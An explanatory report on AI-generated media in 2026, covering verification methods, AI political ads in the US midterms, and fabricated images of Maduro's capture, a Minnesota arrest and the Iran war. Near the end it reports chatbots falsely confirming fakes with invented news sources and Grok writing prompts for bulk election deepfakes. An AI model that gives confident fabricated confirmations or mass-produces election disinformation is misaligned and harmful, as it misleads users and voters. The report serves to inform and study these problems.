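# Realistic synthetic media in elections and news: whether the public can verify it, and what provenance and labelling can do

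## What synthetic media are and how a viewer can check a picture

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an AI system has generated, wholly or in part. A user types a description, or uploads a photograph or voice sample, and the system produces images, video or audio of something that no camera or microphone recorded. Much of this material is used in advertisements, games, jokes and film backgrounds, where it need not mislead anyone.

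A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person, place or event and could pass for a genuine recording. The word comes from the amateur face-swap videos that became widely known in November 2017 (Paris and Donovan, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, 2019). Journalists soon began using it for AI-altered video in general.

The European Union's AI Act defines the term even more broadly. Under Article 3, a "deep fake" is AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles an existing person, animal, thing, place or event and that somebody would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), "existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic person who never lived can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The maker does not have to intend to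 deceive anyone. The Act also distinguishes the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, from the deployer, the person or body that uses it for anything other than purely personal purposes.

Many items combine real and synthetic material. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within days the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The footage was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to Spanish fact-checkers whose work appears in EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a digest from the European Broadcasting Union's verification network.

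Ordinary photographs are also mixtures, in a weaker sense, because software processes nearly all of them. The European Commission treats red-eye removal, noise reduction and minor cropping as standard editing, and inserting or removing a person as a substantial alteration if it changes the meaning. Many edits fall between the two. Removing a passer-by from the background, for example, may be trivial in an advertisement but serious in a news photograph. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a paper on how the AI Act handles this point, calls the line between processing and manipulation "blurry" in its subtitle, which seems fair.

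### Older deceptions, and three separate questions

Deceiving people with a picture does not require AI. Soviet retouchers removed Nikolai Yezhov, a disgraced associate of Stalin's, from a 1937 photograph of the two men. Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for media manipulated with simple, inexpensive tools.

The easiest way to mislead with a picture is to leave it unaltered and change the caption. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of the images and videos behind claims that fact-checkers had examined, found that this was the most common form of image manipulation, and that AI-generated content was rare until the spring of 2023, when it increased dramatically. AI content is still the minority. The European Digital Media Observatory, which collects the work of fact-checkers across the EU, counted 210 articles about AI-made or AI-altered content among 1,361 (15%) in its July 2026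 report, cited here as EDMO (2026). False captions work partly because a photograph makes the text beside it more believable. PBS's *Out of context photos are a powerful low tech form of misinformation* describes experiments in which people more readily believed trivia statements, true or false, when an image accompanied them.

A viewer who wonders whether a picture is "real" may be asking whether AI made it, whether it is an unaltered recording, or whether what it conveys is true. The answers can differ. After Iran's retaliatory strikes on the Gulf states, an account on X posted a picture that supposedly showed the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's tallest tower, on fire. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a fact-check for the Australian agency AAP, traced the picture to 2015. It shows the tower in fog. AI did not make the picture, so even a flawless AI detector would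 not have flagged it, and nobody has shown that anyone altered it. The post's claim was still false, since there was no credible evidence of damage to the tower.

The same fact-check contains the reverse case. Users shared an AI-generated picture of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, lying dead under rubble. He really had died, and Iranian state media had announced his death on 28 February. A viewer who learned that the picture was fake and concluded that Khamenei was alive would have made a worse mistake than one who believed the picture.

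Sometimes the third question stays open. In October 2026 a picture circulated of an elderly French couple in their underwear, whom rioters had supposedly robbed of their clothes. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) established that the image was AI-made, but this did not settle whether the robbery had happened, which the article left unconfirmed.

### Five ways of checking

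The simplest check is to look closely for visual errors. PolitiFact (2026), an American fact-checking organisation, examined a video that supposedly showed Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and found that the lines on the deck did not match those in real photographs of the ship. Such an error is good evidence of a fake, but finding none is very weak evidence that a video is real. Tal Hagin, an analyst of open-source material, told PolitiFact that fabrications are becoming harder for even experienced experts to spot. In experiments, ordinary viewers often do no better than chance at spotting them.

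A detector is software that estimates whether a file is AI-generated. One kind looks for statistical traces that generators leave in the pixels or the sound. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, released in the summer of 2026, gives a score for each frame and an overall probability for the clip, and in principle it works on video from any company's generator. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports mixed results from its trial of the demonstration version.

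Statistical detectors have tended to do well on test collections and worse outside them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, cite a study in which detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* says that laypeople may also find a detector's probability hard to interpret without a plain explanation of where it came from, and that many detectors are better suited to analysts. General chatbots are a poor substitute because they can't reliably identify synthetic media unless the company has connected them to a proper detector. PolitiFact reports Hagin's advice to open the sources a chatbot gives and never rely on its summary alone.

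The other kind of detector reads a watermark, a hidden signal that the maker of an AI system places in the pixels or sound. Google's SynthID is the best known, and a SynthID check identified the Khamenei picture. A positive result is strong evidence that a particular company's tools made or altered at least part of the file. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the picture may come from a generator without that watermark, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal.

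Provenance is information on where a file came from, what made it and how it was changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open technical standard, also called C2PA, for digitally signed provenance records, which are known to the public as Content Credentials. Unlike a statistical detector, a provenance record can support a genuine photograph as well as expose a synthetic one, because a camera can write the record when it takes the picture. But a file without a record may have had one and lost it. A sound record also doesn't verify a caption, so it would not have helped with the one on the Burj Khalifa picture. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the American standards institute, warns that a genuine item with sound technical credentials can create false trust once somebody takes it out of context.

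The last method is ordinary verification, which journalists practised before any of these tools existed. They look for the original, establish the place and time, and seek other witnesses. Summers ran the Burj Khalifa picture through a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of an image online. After air strikes hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 168 people, journalists in the EBU Spotlight network located the site using satellite images, Farsi signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings, and eyewitness videos. Of the five methods, only this one directly checks whether the event happened as described. But it takes time and some skill, and a reverse image search cannot find an original for a newly generated picture.

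A label is a visible notice that content is AI-generated or altered. It is based on a check or the uploader's own admission, and can be no more reliable than that. Labelling some content may also lead people to believe unlabelled content more than they should, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Anyone who sorts pictures into synthetic and genuine, by eye or with software, can miss a synthetic picture or mistake a genuine one for synthetic. The hit rate is the share of synthetic pictures called synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine pictures called synthetic. Suppose a viewer looks at 100 pictures, half of them synthetic, and answers as follows.

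| | Called synthetic | Called genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 synthetic pictures | 40 | 10 |
| 50 genuine pictures | 15 | 35 |

The hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Overall the viewer is right 75 times in 100.

If the viewer then reads an alarming article about deepfakes and grows more suspicious, the hit rate might rise to 90% and the false alarm rate to 40%. The viewer would catch five more fakes but wrongly reject five more genuine pictures, and would still be right 75 times in 100. A study that reported only the hit rate would record an improvement, but a viewer can reach a hit rate of 100% by calling every picture synthetic.

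The share of pictures that are synthetic also affects how often a viewer is right to call one synthetic. Suppose the original viewer, who flags 80% of synthetic pictures and 30% of genuine ones, sees a feed of 1,000 pictures, 50 of them synthetic. The viewer correctly flags 40 synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 285 genuine ones, so about seven of every eight flags are wrong. Experiments often show people equal numbers of real and synthetic items, but a person's feed may have a very different mix.

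### How the pictures have changed since 2022

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the progress of image generators by giving the same prompt to four of them, each among the best available when it came out. They requested a picture of a person in a university meeting room presenting a diagram of mitosis (cell division) on a large screen. The systems were OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (March 2022), DALL-E 3 (October 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), and Google's Nano Banana Pro (November 2025). The pictures become markedly more realistic over less than four years.

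The comparison uses only one prompt and one picture per system, so it illustrates progress but can't measure its rate. It does explain why advice about telltale signs goes out of date. During the Iran war, the Belgian journalist Bram Vandendriessche could dismiss a video of a rocket striking the Burj Khalifa because its smoke looked like something from a cartoon, which he attributed to "a slightly older AI model". Current models leave fewer such flaws for a viewer to notice.

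### What "outpacing" would mean

People may mean several things when they say that synthetic media have outpaced the public's ability to check them, and the evidence could support one of these without supporting the others.

They may mean that more of it is in use. Fact-checkers' output gives a rough measure, since it depends on what they choose to examine. In December 2025, 252 of 1,605 fact-checking articles, or 16%, dealt with AI content, which EDMO reported as a record. The share has not risen steadily since then. It dropped to about 11% in May before reaching 15% in EDMO's report of July 2026. EDMO thought the latest rise probably came from a fashion for AI-generated "fan cams" during the football World Cup.

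They may mean that viewers are getting worse at telling synthetic pictures from real ones. Researchers could test this by showing similar groups of people comparable pictures from older and newer generators. If it is true, the hit rate would be lower, or the false alarm rate higher, for the newer generators.

A correct check may still be of little use if it arrives after most people have seen the picture, so the things to measure are the time from the first post to a published finding and the number of views in between. AAP published its findings on the Iran pictures on 3 March, at most three days after the first of them could have appeared.

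Finally, they may mean that people have stopped believing genuine images. For hours, Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave users the wrong answer that a real photograph of the ruined school in Minab was old, and some took this as proof of a media hoax. Such doubt makes possible the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. The most direct sign that people have stopped believing genuine images would be a rising false alarm rate on genuine news photographs. Surveys of general trust are weaker evidence, since people can tell a pollster that they no longer trust pictures and still believe most of the ones they see.

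## AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, halfway through the president's term. Voters elected the entire House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Candidates, parties and outside groups paid for far more AI-generated advertising than in any earlier election. Because airtime is sold, researchers can measure this growth in dollars, which they can't do for anonymous social media posts.

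*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertisements, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. Many officials and researchers had feared that deepfakes would be widespread before that year's presidential election. In January 2024, a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

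### How Wesleyan counted the ads

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count for the 2026 cycle in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Of the 33 ads listed, 20 had first run since the beginning of April. The list grew quickly over the summer.

| Published | Ads found | Spending on them | From Republican sponsors | From Democratic sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
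|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The party columns give shares of the ads, not of the money. In May, Wesleyan grouped conservative sponsors with Republicans and liberal sponsors with Democrats.

An ad can get onto the Wesleyan Media Project's list if it carries a disclaimer that mentions AI, if news media have reported that it contains AI material, or if AdImpact, the company that supplies the project's spending estimates, has identified it. The project's own coders also flag ads with AI visuals or deepfakes, and the team confirms these before adding them. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the project's September release, covers online ads and ads on broadcast and internet-connected television.

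The totals are minimums, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and a well-made AI shot may look like any other shot. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the team could catch obvious deepfakes but missed less obvious uses. One obvious deepfake, in an ad from the Maine governor's race, showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Political professionals also use AI to draft scripts and record voiceovers, Greenwood notes, and these uses leave no visible sign in the ad. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier.

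The $137 million total also covers more than deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the AI material in these ads ranges from a generic handshake that replaces stock footage to the likeness of a candidate. Wesleyan counts all the estimated spending on each ad, so a million dollars spent on an ad with a two-second synthetic handshake adds as much to the total as a million spent on a fabricated speech. The total therefore understates AI use in advertising but may well overstate spending on deception.

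### Disclosure

By October, nearly three-quarters of the ads on Wesleyan's list had no AI disclaimer. One reason is that disclosure requirements vary by state, as Franz and Ridout (2026) argue in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. More than 30 states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But state laws do not guarantee disclosure even where they exist, as Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*.

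The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% to 27% in under five months, but some of the fall probably comes from the way Wesleyan searched. In May its coders had only just started to look for AI content, so they relied heavily on news reports and on the disclaimers themselves, which made ads with disclaimers more likely to be found. As the coders worked through more advertising, they could add ads whose sponsors had disclosed nothing. The figures can't separate this effect from a real change in sponsors' behaviour.

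The October share is the better guide for that reason, but it probably still overstates how often advertisers disclose their use of AI, because undisclosed ads are harder to find than disclosed ones. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending.

### The total after the vote, and how large it is

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (12 November 2026). This final figure comes from an article by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck adds that it is more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That ratio fits Wesleyan's baseline of under $50,000, so the $187 million probably belongs to the same Wesleyan series.

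The estimated increase is sensitive to errors in the 2024 figure because that figure is so small. Wesleyan described its AI tracking in May as a new line of analysis, and it may have searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. If it missed 90% of that year's spending on AI ads, the true 2024 total would be about half a million dollars, and the increase would be closer to 400-fold than 3,000-fold. AI advertising would still have grown from almost nothing to a substantial business.

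Deck's item also attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, which is hard to reconcile with the October list. About 42 of the 220 ads on that list came from other sponsors. For those 42 to make up only a tenth of the total, the list would have had to grow to about 420 ads in the last three weeks of the campaign, with all the new ones from Republican groups, but spending rose by only a little over a third. The 90% may be a share of spending instead, since Rogelberg reports that Republicans already accounted for 88% of spending in October.

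Even $187 million is small compared with total spending on political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $7 billion very likely covers races for the House, the Senate and governor, as did the project's earlier running totals, such as the one in *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The AI list is a little wider because it also includes some ads about issues rather than candidates.

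The dates do not match exactly either. The $137 million, which runs to 11 October, is 2.0% of $7 billion, and the later $187 million is 2.7%. The first percentage is slightly too low and the second slightly too high, so the share of advertising spending that went to AI ads Wesleyan could identify was between the two, up from about 1% in May. AdImpact projected spending of $11.6 billion for the whole cycle, as TV Technology's *Study* reported, and the $187 million is 1.6% of that.

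These averages hide large differences between races. A voter in a district with little campaigning may never have seen an AI ad, while a voter in Texas had several chances to see one.

### Why most of the ads were Republican

Democrats also used AI. They accounted for about 26 ads (12%) on the October list and roughly $11 million (14%) of the spending in September. But the Republican share was several times larger in every count.

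Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, told Rogelberg that the difference comes from how each party's voters view AI. Campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about how their own supporters will react. Donald Trump and other Republican leaders have openly backed building AI infrastructure, and Ridout expects Republican voters to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads. In the consultants' survey, too, more Republican than Democratic professionals reported using AI every day.

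Wesleyan's method could exaggerate the gap. A fabricated speech by an opponent attracts news coverage and is easy for a coder to notice, while a synthetic street scene behind a candidate's own voice is harder to notice. If Democrats favoured less noticeable uses like this, the list would miss more of their ads. The published shares are not enough to tell whether they did. Even so, the list would have to miss a great many Democratic ads to close a gap of 81% to 12%.

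The spending gap also overstates the gap in what viewers saw, because Republicans got less airtime per dollar. In Senate races in early October, they relied more than Democrats on outside groups, which pay more for each ad, as Ridout explained in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

### The ads about James Talarico

The Texas Senate race between James Talarico, a Democrat, and Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, was among the most expensive in the country. At least three Republican or conservative organisations used an AI-generated likeness of Talarico in their advertisements.

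The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a video in which a synthetic version of the candidate Talarico reads his real old social media posts aloud. It reportedly also praises the posts in comments Talarico never made. The video carries a small notice that it is AI-generated.

The three questions about a picture from the previous section have different answers here. The footage is AI-generated and does not record a real event, but some of what it conveys is true, because Talarico did write the posts. Campaigns have long quoted their opponents' old statements, and few people would object to a narrator reading these posts over a photograph. A synthetic Talarico adds a tone of voice, a facial expression and the impression that he stands by those words today. The genuine quotations may also make invented remarks beside them easier to believe, because a viewer who looked up the posts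 and found them might reasonably conclude that the rest was accurate too. A viewer who sees the small notice learns that the footage is synthetic, but not which words are Talarico's own.

Rogelberg describes an ad from Paxton's campaign that strayed further from the record. In it, an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a fabricated monologue about God and gender. The crayon is absurd enough to warn many viewers that the scene is invented, but they can still take the speech as a fair summary of Talarico's beliefs. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading", and accused his opponents of lying about a candidate.

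A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, published its own AI ads about Talarico. By 22 June they had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to PolitiFact. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so probably fewer than 1.4 million people saw them. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the group was free to run the ads in June. A broader bill that would have required disclosure of AI use in political ads passed the Texas House but stalled in the state Senate, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

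Spending is a poor guide to the reach of ads like these. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas race between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), but Paxton paid for almost none of it, apart from about $800,000 in spending that he coordinated with the party. His campaign could post a video on his X account for free. If supporters, opponents and journalists share it, the video may reach a large audience without adding to a total based on advertising purchases.

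### Whether the ads changed votes

Ten days before the election, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the ads' effect was yet to be seen. After the vote, NPR, the American public radio network, reported that they had not swayed voters. Talarico's victory seems to support that view, because his opponents had repeatedly attributed invented statements to him.

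His win is weak evidence about the ads' effect, however, because a candidate can lose votes to an ad and still win. If the AI ads had moved one in every hundred Texas voters from Talarico to Paxton, Talarico's lead would have shrunk by two percentage points. That would be a large effect for advertising, but he would still have won if he would otherwise have led by three points. The ads could also have helped him, by angering his supporters or winning him sympathy, and the result alone does not show whether they helped or hurt him.

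Other factors also affected the Texas race, in both directions. Erika Franklin Fowler, Wesleyan's third director, described 2026 as a year of low presidential approval and public worry about the cost of living, which tends to hurt the president's party. But Talarico's supporters paid for only 27% of the advertising in the race in early October and 33% in late October. If his win proves that AI ads do not work, it also proves that conventional ads, on which his opponents spent far more, do not work, and few campaign consultants would accept that conclusion.

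A better test would randomly assign people to see a deepfake attack ad, a conventional ad making the same claim, or no political ad, and then compare how they intend to vote. The important comparison is between the deepfake and the conventional ad, because it isolates the effect of the fabrication. Election returns can't be used to measure this effect because campaigns choose where to run their ads, and tend to choose places where the race is already close.

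Voters tell pollsters that they dislike the practice. In a survey by the consultants' association's foundation, which Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% said the same of a synthetic version of the campaign's own candidate's voice. Campaigns that use AI in these ways may still not face a backlash. Voters who disapprove of negative advertising may remember its claims anyway, and a committed Republican is unlikely to vote for a Democrat because of how an ad was made.

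Ridout worries about damage that would not show in any one race's result. Candidates may spend their time denying things they never said instead of explaining what they would do in office. Voters may recognise an ad as AI-made and still absorb its claim, so better detection would help less than hoped. Others may become so unsure of what is true that they stop believing anything, which he told Rogelberg would make it hard for them to base their votes on facts. Ridout has followed the ads closely and his predictions are plausible, but they can't be tested with the spending counts.

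Greenwood points out that campaigns and ad-makers work to tight deadlines, which makes AI tools attractive. If a synthetic ad is quicker to make than a conventional one and persuades voters about equally well, campaigns have enough reason to keep using the tools.

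## Fabricated pictures in breaking news and how they are checked

In breaking news, the first picture of an event may come from an unknown account, and there may be no genuine picture to compare it with for hours. A campaign ad, by contrast, usually has a known sponsor and a target who can reply. Fabricated pictures spread widely in 2026 after the capture of Venezuela's president, an arrest in Minnesota and the outbreak of war with Iran.

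### Nicolás Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced on Truth Social that US forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Within 20 minutes, an X user who goes by Ian Weber had posted a picture of Maduro held by American agents.

Weber told the news agency AFP how he made the picture (Malay Mail, 2026). He gave Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, a short prompt in Spanish asking for a grainy photo of Maduro "detained by American assault forces". He then cropped out the visible Gemini watermark and posted the result. His account had fewer than 78 followers, and he said he wanted to see whether such a small account could make a picture go viral.

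The conservative activist Benny Johnson shared the fabricated picture of Nicolás Maduro's capture on Facebook, where other users reshared the post 14,000 times, according to the PolitiFact article *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted seven fabricated or misrepresented visuals about the capture that together gained over 14 million views on X in under two days, Chopra reported for AFP. Some news organisations were also fooled. Lakić (2026), in *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro's Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets*, found that Balkan news websites had published such pictures on the day of the capture.

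Eurovision News Spotlight's newsletter *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026) reports that members of the European Broadcasting Union's verification network exposed the fakes hours before the White House released a genuine photograph. It also warns that the first photo of a major news event is "now more likely to be fake than real", but it gives no count of events, so this is better read as an experienced checker's impression than as a measurement.

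None of these checkers measured how many people saw both the fake and a correction, but there are signs that few did. On the Monday, Weber commented under his own post that he had made the picture with AI. Almost nobody engaged with the comment, and the picture kept spreading. He left the original up because he feared that fact-checkers would otherwise be unable to trace the picture.

Another fake, which looked like security camera footage of Maduro in his New York cell, lasted much longer. Fact-checkers at Colombia Check exposed it in January, but Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, found Taiwanese news outlets using it two months later. If a correction can fail to reach professional editors in two months, it has probably missed many ordinary viewers too.

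### The altered photograph from Minnesota

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), an Associated Press fact check, gives the timeline in Eastern time. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. At 10:21, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. At 10:54, the official White House account posted an altered version in which she was weeping.

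CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported that Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version. Someone had also darkened the protester's skin, according to The American Prospect (2026). The picture looked highly realistic, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* noted that it had no watermark or other visible sign of alteration.

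This was an easier case than Maduro's because the original had been public for 33 minutes. Many X users replied that the picture looked manipulated. The Associated Press then compared the two versions side by side. The badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain were in the same positions in both, so the pictures could not be two photographs from different moments. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present, said she was calm throughout. The next day she released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

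It was harder to establish which software had made the change. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) at first relied on Google's SynthID detector, which indicated that Google's AI tools had altered the picture. In a later test, the detector classified the same picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy, and The Intercept revised its article and headline two days after publication. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that somebody had probably used AI but it was unclear how. The doubt about the software did not affect the main finding, because anyone could see from the original that the tears were false.

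The White House did not offer a correction. When asked about the picture, its press office pointed to a post by a spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, that read in part, "The memes will continue." Fortune later noted that the administration had often posted cartoonlike AI images before. Few people would mistake those for news photographs, but viewers who see a realistic picture of a real arrest have no such hint that it is a joke. Anyone who relied on the White House account for news of the arrest would have had to find the correction elsewhere.

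### False footage of the war with Iran

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, fakes came from so many accounts that checkers could not follow each one as they had followed Weber's picture. One AI-generated video that appeared to show missiles striking Tel Aviv featured in more than 300 posts and gained tens of millions of views, according to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team (TechBriefly, 2026). On 4 March BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh said the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated videos and images (EBU Spotlight).

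Copeland, also of BBC Verify, estimated that AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images of the war had been viewed hundreds of millions of times in total. Many of the people posting them wanted to earn money from popular posts rather than gain influence. These creators have no reason to stop when a fact-checker exposes one clip, because they can make another within minutes.

The fakes continued for months. From 10 June, accounts on several platforms shared a video of Iranian soldiers firing a shoulder-launched rocket at an American helicopter. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter* (2026) found that the video was AI-generated and had gained 4.9 million views. Real fighting had intensified that week despite a ceasefire, which made the clip more plausible.

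### How a newsroom checks a clip

Fact-checkers work in different orders, but searching for the earliest copy of a clip is a sensible start. They run a still from the clip through a reverse image search such as Google's or TinEye, which sometimes settles the question at once. For example, X users linked a video of a huge explosion to the Iran war, but PolitiFact matched it to an August 2015 BBC video of a chemical warehouse blast in Tianjin, China.

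The earliest copy of a new fake can lead to its maker. Tuquero examined a video of Venezuelans supposedly celebrating Maduro's fall, which had 5.3 million views on X. The earliest version she found was on a TikTok account that had also posted fake clips of Trump. The German broadcaster DW traced another clip to a TikTok video with 13 million views, which its maker had labelled as AI. Anyone with a phone can run such a search, usually in a few minutes.

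Checkers next establish where a picture was taken by comparing its buildings, roads and signs with maps and satellite images. During the Iran war, users shared "before" and "after" satellite pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed radar at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. Summers found that the "before" picture came from Google Maps and showed an American naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture was an AI-altered copy with extra buildings. Al Jazeera reported that two missiles had struck Al Udeid, so a reader who only looked for news of an attack there might have trusted the pictures. A member of the public can compare a famous building or a named base with an online map, but a specialist may need hours to locate an ordinary street with no readable signs.

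Checkers also need to date the picture. A date printed on it is weak evidence, since Weber's fake also had one, reading 3 January. Weather, clothing and visible damage are better evidence if a checker can compare them with material whose date is known. For the Minnesota photograph, the times of the posts on X showed which version came first, and any user could have looked them up.

Checkers then look for other images of the event to compare with the suspect picture. Trump's photograph of Maduro showed him in a grey Nike tracksuit, which did not match his clothes in the fake. SEE Check's *THIS VIRAL IMAGE OF PRESIDENT MADURO'S ARREST IS AI-GENERATED* (2026) also compared the fake with an official video of his arrival in New York, and the clothes differed there too. The public can make this comparison as well as a journalist can, but only once genuine footage exists. There was none in the first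 hours after the capture, and the most useful thing a viewer could do was wait before sharing.

Journalists also ask the uploader where the file came from and request the original. Weber sent AFP a screenshot of his prompt, which is direct evidence of fabrication. Contacting the source can also clear a genuine picture. In December 2026 a photograph of Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, watching football with his father was found to contain an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) traces the watermark to an edit made to protect the family's privacy, and a version without the AI edit later became available. Members of the public rarely get replies to such requests, but they can read an uploader's profile. The person behind one Instagram slideshow of Maduro fakes advertised themselves as a "Professional in artificial intelligence".

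Technical tools work best alongside these steps. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes how the network tested Weber's picture. The most common version looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker, which makes a watermark harder to detect. The checkers looked for a cleaner copy, and the SynthID detector found Google's watermark in small areas of it. They also compared the agents' insignia and the aircraft with what was known of the operation. The slideshow pictures were easier to check because the detector found watermarks across large parts of every one.

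Members of the public can now run the same watermark check by uploading a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot. They should first look for the cleanest copy, and the Minnesota case is a good reason not to rely on a single result.

### Asking a chatbot instead

Many people skip these checks and ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Weber watched X users ask Grok about his Maduro picture, and it sometimes told them the picture was authentic.

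Early in 2026, NewsGuard tested whether three chatbots could recognise AI-generated videos. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos based on false claims, and removed Sora's moving logo with a free online service. They then asked the chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports the results, including those for videos that still had the logo.

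| Chatbot | Failed to identify the video, logo removed | Failed to identify the video, logo visible | Admitted it could not reliably tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 answers per chatbot, two for each video, so ChatGPT would have been right three times in 40. The ranking of the chatbots is less certain than the finding that all three did badly, because the test used so few videos, all from one generator. It also used only synthetic videos, so it measured how often the chatbots recognised fakes but not how often they mistook real videos for fakes.

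The wrong answers were often confident and detailed. In an earlier NewsGuard investigation, ChatGPT and Gemini accepted as real a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old child, and both responded that news sources had confirmed the event. Grok mistook the Sora logo on one video for that of a broadcaster called "Sora News", which does not exist. Such answers may be worse than no answer, because they give users invented evidence that the fake is real. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, but the chatbot's answers had seldom disclosed this to the testers.

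Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own generator. It recognised all five that NewsGuard tried, even without their visible watermarks, because it could detect the invisible SynthID watermark. Sora videos don't carry SynthID, so Gemini couldn't use it to identify them.

### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, studied chatbots and election falsehoods between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study. The researchers first posed as sympathisers of election conspiracy theories and sent six chatbots false claims in writing. All six rejected the claims, even when pressed, but about half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

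The researchers then asked AI tools to fabricate evidence for the same claims, and every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the procedure in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). To test whether somebody could produce such material in bulk, the team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for it. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. Norden said every tool then made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, but he did not say that the tools complied every time.

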